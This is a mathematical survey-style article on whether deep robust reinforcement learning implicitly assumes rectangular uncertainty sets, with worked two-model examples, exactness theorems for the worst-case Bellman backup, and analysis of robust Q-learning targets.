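# Does deep robust reinforcement learning assume rectangular uncertainty?

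## Worst-case training and rectangular uncertainty sets

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent is usually a program that controls something, such as a robot arm or a game character, and it usually learns in a simulator. Simulators never exactly match reality. The real arm may weigh a little more than the simulated one, or its joints may have more friction, and a controller that did well in training may do badly on the real arm. Robust reinforcement learning tries to guard against this by replacing the single simulator with a set of possible environments and looking for behaviour that does as well as possible in the worst of them. Deep robust reinforcement learning does the same with neural networks in place of the lookup tables of the older theory.

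In *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Ou and Bi (2024) trace the subject back to the 1970s and credit its modern form to two independent 2005 publications, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Both assume rectangularity, which allows a separate worst case for every situation the agent can meet. Physical uncertainty seldom fits this assumption. For example, an arm of unknown weight has a single weight that affects every movement it makes. Most later theory keeps the assumption anyway. It is harder to tell whether deep methods also keep it without stating it, and the answer depends on exact definitions.

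### Decision processes and the worst-case return

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states) and a transition kernel P. For every state s and action a, the kernel gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Many authors call the kernel the "model".

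A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has observed so far. Either kind may randomize. A policy and a kernel together determine how likely every course of events is, and so they determine the expected discounted return:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In problems that always end after a few steps, γ can equal 1, which means no discounting.

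If the kernel is known, the agent's task is to maximize R(π, P) over policies. If it is not, the designer writes down an uncertainty set 𝒫, a set of kernels that ought to contain the true one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the case of a designer who has only a finite record of past transitions. The designer can estimate each probability from the record and then admit every kernel whose entries lie within some margin ε of the estimates, with a smaller margin where there are more observations. The robust problem is then

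max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of the policy π. Researchers often describe the problem as a game between the agent, which picks a policy, and an adversary, often called "nature", which picks the kernel that minimizes that policy's return. The agent's policy can react to events during the episode, but in this formulation the adversary picks one kernel before the episode begins and cannot change it.

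### Rectangular and coupled sets

An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair:

𝒫 = ×₍ₛ,ₐ₎ 𝒫ₛₐ

Each 𝒫ₛₐ is a set of distributions over next states. The adversary picks a kernel from 𝒫 by taking one distribution from each 𝒫ₛₐ, and no choice restricts any other. An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, 𝒫 = ×ₛ 𝒫ₛ, so the distributions for two actions at the same state may depend on each other, while different states remain independent. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is therefore s-rectangular. Grand-Clément gives a test for s-rectangularity that splices two kernels from the set, using the first kernel's rows at some states and the second kernel's rows at the rest. The set is s-rectangular if the result belongs to it for every pair of kernels and every choice of states. A set that fails the test is called coupled, because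 the distributions chosen at one state restrict those available at another.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference with a process that has three unknown probabilities. The probabilities x and y belong to actions a and b at one state, and z belongs to another state. If each can independently take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and y must equal 2x, the two actions constrain each other and the set is only s-rectangular. If z must also equal x, the set is coupled, because a single number then fixes the dynamics at both states.

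The two rectangular forms can be read as differing in what the adversary knows. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, as Ou and Bi explain, the adversary in effect observes the agent's action before choosing the probabilities, whereas under s-rectangularity it must choose them first. The difference can be large, as another example from Suilen and colleagues shows. One action gives a reward of 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, and the other action has these odds reversed, with x between 0.1 and 0.9. An adversary that knows the action can always make the lower reward 90 per cent likely, so the agent's expected reward is 55. An adversary that must commit in advance does best with x = 0.5, which raises the expected reward to 75.

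Ou and Bi also warn that research communities define rectangularity differently. Some define it through one-step conditional probabilities, others through nested worst-case expectations. The product definition is the most common in work on robust decision processes.

The main reason for assuming rectangularity is computational. For convex sets of either rectangular kind, there are polynomial-time methods for finding the worst-case return of a given policy. For coupled sets the same task is NP-hard in general, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément presents a proof that needs only one action per state. The agent then has nothing to decide, but the adversary's problem can still encode the search for a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a graph that visits every node exactly once. The task can still be easy for particular coupled sets.

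### The pendulum and the rectangular extension

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, explain what rectangularity means physically with a pendulum whose mass and rod length are unknown. Each value of the pair ψ = (mass, length) yields one complete kernel, which describes how the pendulum moves from every angle and speed under every push. The kernels for all possible values of ψ form a coupled set, because a pendulum that is heavy when it hangs to the left is also heavy when it hangs to the right. Zouitine and colleagues call this kind of problem a parametric robust Markov decision process (MDP). Simulators of robots and vehicles tend to produce such sets because their designers are uncertain about a handful of physical constants.

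Any coupled set has a rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The (s,a)-rectangular extension contains every kernel that can be formed by choosing, separately at each state-action pair, a next-state distribution that some kernel in the original set assigns there. This can make it much larger than the original set. Ten candidate kernels over six state-action pairs can give up to a million combinations, nearly all of which nobody considered possible. For the pendulum, the extension includes a kernel in which the bob is heavy whenever the agent tries to lift it and light whenever the agent tries to slow it down.

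Zouitine and colleagues say that under rectangularity, the pendulum's mass and length at one step can be completely unrelated to those at the step before. Strictly speaking, rectangularity concerns states and actions rather than time. A single kernel from the extension, kept for the whole episode, describes a pendulum whose mass depends on its angle, its speed and the push it receives. But a swinging pendulum is in a new state at nearly every step, so its mass can still jump from step to step.

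### Fixed and step-by-step adversaries

The shape of the uncertainty set is separate from whether the adversary can switch kernels during an episode. A fixed adversary picks one kernel from the set and keeps it for the whole episode, while a step-by-step adversary may pick a new one at every time step. Suilen and colleagues trace this distinction to two 2005 papers. Iyengar calls the models static and dynamic, and Nilim and El Ghaoui call them time-stationary and time-varying.

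For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the distinction does not affect the agent's best worst-case return. Iyengar proved this for stationary policies, and Grand-Clément gives a version, for closed sets over finitely many states and actions, in which both sides may use the full history. This probably explains why much of the literature switches between the two adversaries without comment. The result does not extend to coupled sets.

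A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much the worst-case return can differ between a fixed adversary and one that chooses a kernel at each step. There are two states, one action, and a reward of 1 whenever the process stays in the same state. One kernel always leads to the first state, the other always leads to the second, and the uncertainty set contains these two kernels and all their mixtures. A fixed adversary cannot reduce the return to zero, because under any single kernel the process sometimes stays where it is. A step-by-step adversary can alternate between the two kernels so that the process moves at every step and the return is zero.

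The agent's problem also depends on what the step-by-step adversary has observed when it picks, and Grand-Clément separates three cases. If the adversary has observed the current state and action, the agent faces the same problem as under the (s,a)-rectangular extension, however tightly coupled the original set was. If it has observed only the state, the agent faces the same problem as under the s-rectangular extension, with the agent limited to stationary policies unless that extension is convex. If it must pick before observing the state, it is more constrained, and some of the coupling can survive.

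### Two models, one decision

The smallest problem in which this changes what the agent should do has two models, A and B, and one decision. A random transition takes the agent from the start to state L or state R. At L the agent can play safe or bet, and at R it has no choice. A win gives a reward of 1, anything else gives 0, and there is no discounting.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching L (otherwise R) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
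| Probability of winning at L after playing safe | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of winning at L after betting | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of winning at R | 1 | 0 |

The uncertainty set contains A and B and nothing else. Suilen and colleagues call a problem with a finite list of candidate models a multi-environment MDP. They note that such problems are in general non-rectangular and have a fixed adversary, since choosing a model means choosing it everywhere and for the whole episode. Here the coupling is easy to see. If betting wins at L, then R is a sure loss, and if betting loses at L, then R is a sure win. The returns of the two policies are:

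| Policy at L | Return under A | Return under B | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safe | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37 | 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.03 | 0.03 |

Betting has the better worst-case return because it gives a reward in the model where R does not. Playing safe has a much higher return under A but almost none under B. Mixing the two does not help. An agent that bets with probability q has a return of 0.03 + 0.07q under B, which is the lower of its two returns for every q below 1. That return rises with q, so the best choice is to bet every time.

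The rectangular extension of this set contains eight kernels, six of them new, because it combines two possible odds of reaching L, two possible outcomes of a bet and two possible outcomes at R. (The s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular extensions coincide here, because the odds of the safe action are the same in both models.) On one of the new kernels, the agent reaches L with probability 0.1, the bet loses, and R loses too, so betting returns 0. Playing safe returns at least 0.03 on all eight kernels. The ranking therefore flips, and an agent that optimizes over the extension plays safe.

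A step-by-step adversary that observes the state produces the same reversal using only A and B. If the agent bets, the adversary switches to A when the agent arrives at L and to B when it arrives at R, so the agent never wins. If the adversary has to pick its second kernel before it knows where the agent has landed, betting still guarantees 0.10, because either kernel makes one of the two states a win. In this problem, the adversary breaks the coupling by knowing the state, and its freedom to change kernels over time is harmless without that knowledge.

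### The charge against deep methods

Zouitine and colleagues write that the main robust deep learning algorithms optimize for parametric sets like that of the pendulum, but let the adversary choose a new mass and length at every step, regardless of its previous choice. On this account, the designer specifies a coupled set and the training procedure then removes the coupling. These algorithms include RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), in which a second neural network learns to disturb the agent with external forces, and M2TD3, in which a second network learns to choose damaging physical parameters. Zouitine and colleagues argue that the resulting policies are too conservative because the agent prepares for sequences of conditions that may never occur, and they propose limiting how far the parameter can move per step during training.

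Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) make a broader version of this complaint in a companion paper, *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*. They argue that most recent work on deep robust learning builds on the step-by-step adversary, although users mostly want protection against a fixed one. For example, a controller that stabilizes aircraft should cope with a range of geometries, masses and atmospheric conditions, but an aircraft does not change its geometry from one moment to the next. They concede that the fixed problem is harder, because its best policy may need memory and is NP-hard to find. Their method searches only among stationary policies, and its supporting theory assumes a rectangular set.

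The charge seems plausible, but it conflates several things that "assuming rectangularity" could mean. One is that the uncertainty set, as stated, is rectangular. A paper may define its set by placing a separate ball of distributions around an estimate at every state-action pair, which makes the set rectangular by construction. The assumption is then explicit in the definition, even if the word "rectangular" never appears in the paper.

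Another sense, and the one closest to the charge, is an assumption in the update rule, the step by which the algorithm revises its value estimates or its policy. The stated set may be coupled, as with the pendulum, while the algorithm looks for a new worst case at each state it processes. It usually does this with the worst-case Bellman backup, which depends on the set only through its local pieces. The set's definition therefore can't show whether the algorithm makes this assumption. That depends on when the algorithm takes the minimum and what information the minimizing side has at that moment.

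The last is an assumption in the resulting policy, where the trained agent behaves as if the set were rectangular. A rectangular update rule does not guarantee this. If one entry in the two-model example is changed so that R is a sure win under both models, the set is still coupled, because the odds of reaching L still go together with the outcome of a bet. But playing safe now has a worst-case return of 0.37, against 0.10 for betting, over both the set and its rectangular extension, so an algorithm that ignores the coupling would lose nothing. A cautious policy also does not prove that the algorithm took a rectangular worst case. The agent may play safe because it trained on an average over models, or because its training stopped short of the optimum.

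## What a worst-case Bellman backup can see of the model set

Most algorithms for robust decision processes repeat one calculation. They keep an estimate v(s) of the return that the agent can still guarantee from each state s, and they revise it with the worst-case Bellman backup:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫 of Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here r(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ under action a. For each action, the backup finds the lowest expected value of reward plus discounted next value under any kernel in 𝒫. It then keeps the action with the highest such value. Value iteration repeats the backup until v stops changing. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) point out in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that virtually all current algorithms for robust decision processes, including policy iteration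 and recent policy mirror descent methods, depend on a recursion of this kind.

The formula does not require 𝒫 to be rectangular. Grand-Clément notes that the backup is a contraction for any closed uncertainty set, meaning that applying it to two different estimates shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Value iteration therefore always converges to a single value function v̂, which the backup leaves unchanged. Because this also holds for coupled sets, convergence is no evidence that v̂ is the value the designer wanted to compute.

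### Same marginals, same answer

The inner minimum ranges over whole kernels, but the expression inside it uses only one row of the kernel, the distribution over next states for the pair (s, a). What matters about 𝒫 is therefore which distributions its kernels assign to that pair. This collection is the (s,a)-marginal of the set:

𝒫ₛₐ = { P(s, a, ·) : P in 𝒫 }

The backup does not depend on which rows occur together in the same kernel. Two sets with the same marginals have the same backup, the same v̂ and the same greedy policy, which takes the maximizing action in every state. A coupled set and its (s,a)-rectangular extension have the same marginals by construction, so the backup gives the same result for both.

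In the two-model example, the calculation works backward from the end. At L, playing safe wins with probability 0.3 under both models, while the bet loses under A, so the calculation chooses safe and v(L) = 0.3. R loses under B, so v(R) = 0. At the start, model A gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.27 and model B gives 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.03, so the start is worth 0.03. The calculation uses the outcome of the bet from A and the outcome at R from B, although no model in the set contains both. The best policy is to bet, which guarantees a winning probability of 0.10.

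Another pair of models shows how much the marginals leave out. In model C, the agent reaches L with probability 0.9, and both the bet and R are sure losses. In model D, it reaches L with probability 0.1, and both are sure wins. Playing safe wins with probability 0.3 in either model. The set {C, D} has the same marginals as {A, B}, but now a good outcome at L goes together with a good outcome at R.

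| Uncertainty set | Best policy | Its worst-case return | Policy from the backup | Value from the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | Bet | 0.10 | Safe | 0.03 |
| {C, D} | Safe | 0.27 | Safe | 0.03 |
| Rectangular extension of either | Safe | 0.03 | Safe | 0.03 |

The backup leads to the wrong policy on {A, B}, and on {C, D} it leads to the right policy but understates that policy's guarantee by a factor of nine.

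The mistake comes from taking the minimum before computing the full return. A designer could instead compute each policy's full return under A and under B, then take the lower one, which gives the correct 0.10 for betting. This is easy with two models and two policies, but not for coupled sets in general.

### When the recursion is exact

A theorem in Grand-Clément's notes settles which sets the backup handles correctly. For a closed uncertainty set 𝒫, these three statements are equivalent:

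- For every reward function, discount factor and starting distribution, the best worst-case return over 𝒫 equals the average of v̂ over the starting states.
- For every table of numbers U(s, a, s′), a single kernel in 𝒫 minimizes Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) U(s, a, s′) at all state-action pairs at once.
- The convex hull of 𝒫, meaning the set of all mixtures of its kernels, is (s,a)-rectangular.

The condition on U, which stands for reward plus discounted next value, is the simultaneous solvability property. It means that the worst case at one pair never conflicts with the worst case at another. The set {A, B} lacks this property because, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, only A minimizes the outcome of the bet and only B minimizes the outcome at R.

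To see why exactness implies the property, take any table U and set γ = 0, so that only the first reward counts. Let the reward be U(s, a, s′) minus a constant for each pair, chosen so that the lowest expected reward at every pair is zero. Then v̂ is zero everywhere, and if the recursion is exact, no policy can guarantee more than zero. Suppose an agent starts in a uniformly random state and picks a uniformly random action. Its expected return under any kernel is the average of the expected rewards at all pairs, none of which is negative. Since the agent cannot guarantee more than zero, some kernel makes this average zero. Every expected reward is then zero under that kernel, so it is the worst kernel at every pair at once.

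A separating-plane argument shows that the property implies rectangularity. Suppose the property holds but the hull is not a product. Then some kernel P′ lies outside the hull even though each of its rows occurs in it. A plane separates any closed convex set from a point outside it, so there is a table U for which P′ has a lower total, summed over all pairs, than any kernel in the hull. But the property implies that a single kernel in 𝒫 reaches the lowest possible value at every pair, so P′ cannot have a lower total than that kernel.

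Rectangularity makes the recursion exact. If the hull is a product, one kernel P* in 𝒫 is the worst at every pair when U is the reward plus γv̂. The greedy policy is then optimal against P*, and P* is the worst kernel for the greedy policy, so the two form a saddle point. The greedy policy's return against P*, which is v̂ averaged over the starting states, is therefore the best worst-case return of any policy.

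The theorem concerns the hull because minimizing a linear function never requires a point from the middle of a set. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one action, where a kernel consists of two probabilities, p and q, of moving to the first state. The uncertainty set contains the four corners of the square of possible values and its centre. It is not a product, since it contains (0, 0) and (½, ½) but not (0, ½). The recursion is still exact on it, because some corner always gives a value at least as low as the centre does. {A, B} is different because it does not become a product even after mixing. Its hull is a line segment, while the product of the hull's marginals is a three-dimensional box.

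The theorem is stated "for every reward function", so it shows only that if the hull is not a product, the backup fails for some choice of reward, discount and starting distribution. A designer usually has one reward in mind, and the backup may be exact for that reward even if the set is coupled. The backup can fail in a single step from a random starting state, since the argument above uses γ = 0.

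### Coupling between actions at one state

A slightly different backup preserves the links between actions at the same state. The agent chooses a probability π(s, a) for each action, and one kernel then applies to all of them:

(Tₛv)(s) = max over π(s, ·) of min over P in 𝒫 of Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The s backup depends on the model set through its s-marginals, each of which lists the combinations of rows that can occur together at one state. In the earlier example of two actions with rewards of 50 and 100 and opposite odds, the (s,a) backup gives 55 and the s backup gives the correct 75. In the two-model example, both give 0.03 because the conflict is between states L and R, and the s backup still allows a separate worst kernel for each state.

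Grand-Clément proves the matching theorem that the s backup is exact for all rewards, discounts and starting distributions if and only if the convex hull of the set is s-rectangular. Simultaneous solvability now requires one kernel that minimizes, at every state, the total over that state's actions. The proof has the same structure, with an extra adjustment to the rewards that makes it optimal to choose every action with equal probability. "Exact" also has a different meaning here, because v̂ is the best worst-case return over the hull rather than over the set itself. If the set is s-rectangular but not convex, an agent with memory can sometimes guarantee more than v̂.

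Much deep reinforcement learning estimates the value of the current policy and then improves the policy separately, instead of maximizing inside the backup. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that this doesn't avoid the problem, because even for evaluating a given stationary policy, only the two rectangular kinds of set make a worst-case recursion correct in full generality. They conclude only that solving coupled problems takes something other than dynamic programming, such as approximation or an algorithm built for a particular kind of set.

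### The error is always pessimistic

The backup can be wrong on a coupled set, but only in one direction. Write 𝒫⁺ for the rectangular extension of 𝒫. Since 𝒫⁺ contains every kernel in 𝒫, the minimum over 𝒫⁺ cannot be higher than the minimum over 𝒫. For every policy π, then,

min over P in 𝒫⁺ of R(π, P) ≤ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

This inequality survives when each side takes its own best policy. The backup's value is the best worst-case return over 𝒫⁺, so it can never exceed the best worst-case return over 𝒫. Applying the inequality to the greedy policy gives a little more:

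value from the backup ≤ worst-case return of the greedy policy over 𝒫 ≤ best worst-case return over 𝒫

The three numbers are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.10 for {A, B}, and 0.03, 0.27 and 0.27 for {C, D}. A designer can therefore treat the exact backup's value as a guarantee for every model in the set, but estimates from samples or neural networks can err in either direction.

The guarantee can be far below what another policy would achieve in the worst case. Suppose that playing safe in the two-model example wins with probability 0.01 instead of 0.3. The backup still selects it, because it assigns the bet a value of zero. The agent's worst-case return falls to 0.001, while betting would still guarantee 0.10. The ratio between these two returns grows without bound as the safe action's probability of winning approaches zero.

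The error disappears if a single kernel in 𝒫 is the worst at every state and action for the given reward. By the saddle-point argument, no policy can then guarantee more than the greedy one. This condition might hold for a robot with a battery of unknown capacity, if a smaller battery is worse whatever the robot is doing. It also holds in the earlier variant where R is a sure win under both models, because model A is then the worst everywhere.

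The actions that the agent rejects also have to meet this condition. In the original two-model example, B is a worst model at the start, at R and for playing safe, so the backup's value of 0.03 is exactly right for the safe policy. But the backup values the bet as if it lost, even though it wins under B. A designer who tests the trained policy on both models will see the predicted worst-case performance, but won't learn from the test that a better policy exists. The condition is stricter than necessary, because a conflict does no harm if it is at a state the agent can never reach or over an action that would be a bad choice anyway.

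### Why the two adversaries coincide on rectangular sets

The same reasoning explains Iyengar's result, quoted by Zouitine and colleagues, that fixed and step-by-step adversaries are equally damaging to a stationary policy on an (s,a)-rectangular set. A step-by-step adversary can pick the same model at every step, so it does at least as much damage as a fixed one.

If the model set is a product and the agent's policy is fixed and stationary, an adversary that chooses at every step can do no more harm than one that fixes a kernel at the outset. The step-by-step adversary faces an ordinary decision process, whose states are the agent's state-action pairs and whose actions at each pair are the distributions in 𝒫ₛₐ. Such a process has an optimal stationary policy, so the adversary can do equally well by always using the same distribution at each pair. Those choices form a kernel. A product set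 contains that kernel, so the fixed adversary could have chosen it too.

Without rectangularity, the last step fails. The adversary's best reply is still one distribution per state-action pair, but the kernel these distributions form may lie outside the set. Against the betting policy, that kernel combines the loss at L from model A with the loss at R from model B, which a fixed adversary cannot do. Facing a step-by-step adversary that observes both state and action is the same problem as facing the (s,a)-rectangular extension. The (s,a) backup solves that problem, so an algorithm built on it prepares the agent for the step-by-step adversary, regardless of which adversary the designer intended.

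Iyengar added that stationary policies are not optimal against a fixed adversary. This cannot be true of worst-case return on closed (s,a)-rectangular sets, because the saddle point means that no policy, with or without memory, can improve on the best stationary one. Iyengar may have meant that an agent with memory can learn which kernel it faces and do better when that kernel is not the worst one. On coupled sets, however, memory can raise the worst-case return.

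### Factor sets

The main coupled sets on which the recursion still works are the r-rectangular ones, where r is the number of hidden factors and has nothing to do with the reward. Each factor i is a distribution wᵢ over next states, and every row of the kernel is a known mixture of the factors:

P(s, a, ·) = Σᵢ uₛₐ(i) wᵢ, with each wᵢ chosen independently from its own set 𝒲ᵢ

Each transition works like two draws. The first picks a factor with the known probabilities uₛₐ(i), and the second picks the next state from that factor's distribution. The rows are coupled because they share factors, so a change in w₁ alters every row in which w₁ has weight.

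Having factors is not what makes the problem easy. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, show that any uncertainty set whatsoever has a factor form, with one factor for each state-action pair. What helps is that the factors vary independently. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, the lowest expected next value at a pair is

min over P in 𝒫 of Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) = Σᵢ uₛₐ(i) × min over wᵢ in 𝒲ᵢ of Σₛ′ wᵢ(s′) v(s′)

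The minimum on the right does not depend on s or a, so each factor has the same worst version wherever it appears. A single kernel in the set is therefore the worst at every state-action pair, and the backup makes no error. Goyal and Grand-Clément show that some stationary policy is then optimal.

Grand-Clément explains this another way, by adding the factors as extra states. From s, action a leads to factor state i with the known probability uₛₐ(i), and from there nature picks wᵢ. The enlarged problem is (s,a)-rectangular, so the coupling arose only because the original problem left out the factor states.

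The condition on rewards is essential because, if the reward depends on the next state, a factor's effect on the return depends on the current state and action, so different state-action pairs can have different worst versions of the same factor. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a single factor, an unknown probability p that the next state is the first one, whatever the agent does. The rewards in effect make the agent guess whether it will stay or move. With γ = 0.9, the (s,a) backup values every action in both states at −10, because it picks the worst p separately for each guess. The best stationary policy randomizes and guarantees about −3.3, and a policy with memory can do better.

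Researchers turned to non-rectangular sets to make robust policies less conservative, but r-rectangular sets don't achieve this even where they are tractable. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that when rewards don't depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over an r-rectangular set as over its rectangular extension. The extension contains many kernels that the r-rectangular set excludes, but none of them lowers the worst case. The same paper also identifies several new kinds of coupled set on which the recursion works under the same condition on rewards. For policy evaluation, each of these sets is also equivalent to a rectangular set.

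Some other coupled sets become tractable if the state includes a record of nature's past choices. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, nature may depart from a reference kernel at most k times in an episode. Grand-Clément adds the number of departures so far to the state, so that a backup on the enlarged states enforces the limit. A related class, the k-rectangular sets, uses a label for which kernels are still possible. Both approaches assume that the agent observes nature's past choices as well as the resulting states. In the two-model example, the label at L would be A or B, and the backup would give min(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.10, which matches the coupled optimum. But the policy that achieves this value plays safe under A and bets under B, and an agent that has only observed its arrival at L cannot tell which model it is in.

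## Robust Q-learning with neural networks

The worst-case Bellman backup needs the set of possible next-state distributions at every state and action. A program that learns from experience has none of these distributions, only single transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that usually all come from one simulator or dataset. Robust Q-learning uses samples from this single source, called the nominal kernel, to estimate the worst case over a whole set of kernels.

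Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each transition, it moves the estimate a little toward a target:

y = r + γV(s′), where V(s′) = max over b of Q(s′, b)

In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network computes Q, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target y. The robust versions keep most of this procedure but compute y differently, so any assumption about the shape of the uncertainty set enters through that computation.

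### The contamination target

The simplest robust target comes from Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. At each state-action pair, nature must keep a share 1 − R of the nominal distribution p̄ and can replace the remaining share R with any distribution q:

𝒫ₛₐ = { (1 − R) p̄(s, a, ·) + R q : q any distribution over states }

The worst q puts all its probability on the state with the lowest value, so the learner doesn't have to search for it. The only unknown left is the expected next value under p̄, and the next state that the learner observes gives an unbiased estimate of that. Wang and Zou write their update in costs. In rewards, the target is

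y = r + γ [ (1 − R) V(s′) + R × min over x of V(x) ]

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and R is 0.2. The nominal kernel leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 6, and the worst state anywhere is worth 0. The robust target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 if the agent lands in the first state and 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 6 = 5.32 if it lands in the second. The robust targets average 6.76, while the ordinary targets average 8.2. Wang and Zou prove that the version with a lookup table converges to the optimal robust Q with probability 1, and that it needs as many samples as ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor.

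The minimum in this formula is taken separately for each state-action pair, so the choice of q at one pair does not restrict the choice at any other. Wang and Zou explicitly assume that the uncertainty set is a product over these pairs and that nature can pick a new kernel at every step.

In this case, rectangularity does not affect the target, because the worst state is the same wherever the agent is. A coupled set that required a single q everywhere would give the same target (such a set is a case of the r-rectangular sets described earlier). However, the contamination set describes an unknown mass or friction poorly, because such a parameter can help the agent in one state and hurt it in another.

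### A ball of distributions and its dual

Other algorithms let nature choose any distribution within some distance of the nominal one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example above, a ball of radius ρ = 0.2 lets nature move 0.2 of the probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The expected next value falls to 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 6, and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

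This calculation uses the nominal probabilities, which the learner does not have. Panaganti and colleagues avoid the problem with a dual formula, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number η:

lowest expected next value = max over η of { (1 − ρ)η − E[ (η − V(s′))₊ ] }

The expectation is under the nominal kernel, and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes a "fail state" with value 0, such as a robot having fallen and being unable to get up. In the example, the best η is 10, which gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 6, as before. With η fixed at 10, the learner can compute a target from each observed transition. The target is 8.2 after landing in the state worth 10 and 4.6 after landing in the state worth 6, and the average is 6.4.

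Each state-action pair has its own best η, and a large problem has too many pairs to solve for each η separately. Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), the algorithm of Panaganti and colleagues, trains a second network g(s, a) to output η. Each round fits g to the recorded transitions, uses g to compute the targets, and then fits Q to those targets. Panaganti and colleagues prove that minimizing one average loss over all functions g gives the same result, on average over the data, as minimizing separately at every pair. The proof relies on being able to change g at some pairs without changing it at others, much as a rectangular set lets nature choose the transition probabilities at each pair independently.

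The contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of the same size. A larger set can only lower the worst case, so the contamination set's target of 6.76 is higher than the ball's 6.4. This contradicts Wang and Zou's description of the ball as the less conservative of the two.

*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) adapts DQN to continuous states, using a ball in Sinkhorn distance as the uncertainty set. This distance depends on how much probability moves and how far, and includes an entropy term that smooths the worst case. For each stored transition, the algorithm generates candidate next states from a distribution that the designer chooses, and evaluates the reward and the network's value at each. It then solves for a single dual variable λ, which sets the penalty for moving probability away from the next state that actually occurred. The resulting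 worst-case value is the target for that transition.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that solving for λ separately for each transition biases the target upward. In the total variation example, a learner that chose η after seeing the next state would pick 10 in one case and 6 in the other. The targets would then be 8.2 and 5.32, which average 6.76 instead of 6.4. An algorithm with this bias is less pessimistic than its declared set requires, but coupling does not cause the difference. Lu and colleagues estimate the bias in one of their experiments and find it small relative to the effect of the robust penalty.

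### Whether shared weights restore the coupling

A neural network computes all its value estimates from the same weights instead of storing a separate number for each state-action pair, so an update at one state also changes the values at others. This may seem to bring back some of the coupling that the target leaves out.

The sets {A, B} and {C, D} from the previous section show that a network's shared weights can't capture the link between outcomes at L and R. The two sets have the same local pieces, so every robust target is the same for both. Training any network on both problems with the same transitions, nominal kernel and random seed therefore produces identical weights and identical policies. But the best policy is to bet under {A, B} and play safe under {C, D}, so the trained network must be wrong on at least one of them. A network with limited capacity might happen to learn to bet,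 but it would then also bet under {C, D}, where betting is a mistake. Shared weights restrict which value functions the network can represent, but they don't encode that a win at L goes together with a loss at R.

The network for the dual variable ties together the solutions of the worst-case problems, but its errors lower the expected target, whereas a real restriction on which kernels nature can combine could only raise the worst case. The dual formula takes a maximum over η, so any output other than the best η lowers the expected target. In the example, an output of 6 instead of 10 lowers it from 6.4 to 5.32.

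Greater network capacity doesn't remove the rectangularity assumption either. The performance bound that Panaganti and colleagues prove for RFQI contains one error term for the Q network, one for the dual network and one for the finite amount of data. As more accurate networks and more data shrink these terms, the learned policy approaches the best policy for the rectangular set.

### Features, parameters and ensembles

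Some designs do put information about the model into the learner. Linear features are the least promising of these. Wang and Zou also estimate the worst-case value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of given features of the state. The features restrict the value estimates, as a network's weights do, but the uncertainty set is still the contamination set.

The situation is different if the features describe the kernels. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds its uncertainty set from a linear mixture model of the dynamics and proves that the standard (s,a)-rectangular set can be strictly more conservative. Structure in the kernels can therefore exclude implausible distributions. But a set smaller than the standard ball can still be a product over states, so this result alone does not show that the set links one state to another. If the links come from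 hidden factors that vary independently, the set is r-rectangular, and the earlier results for such sets apply.

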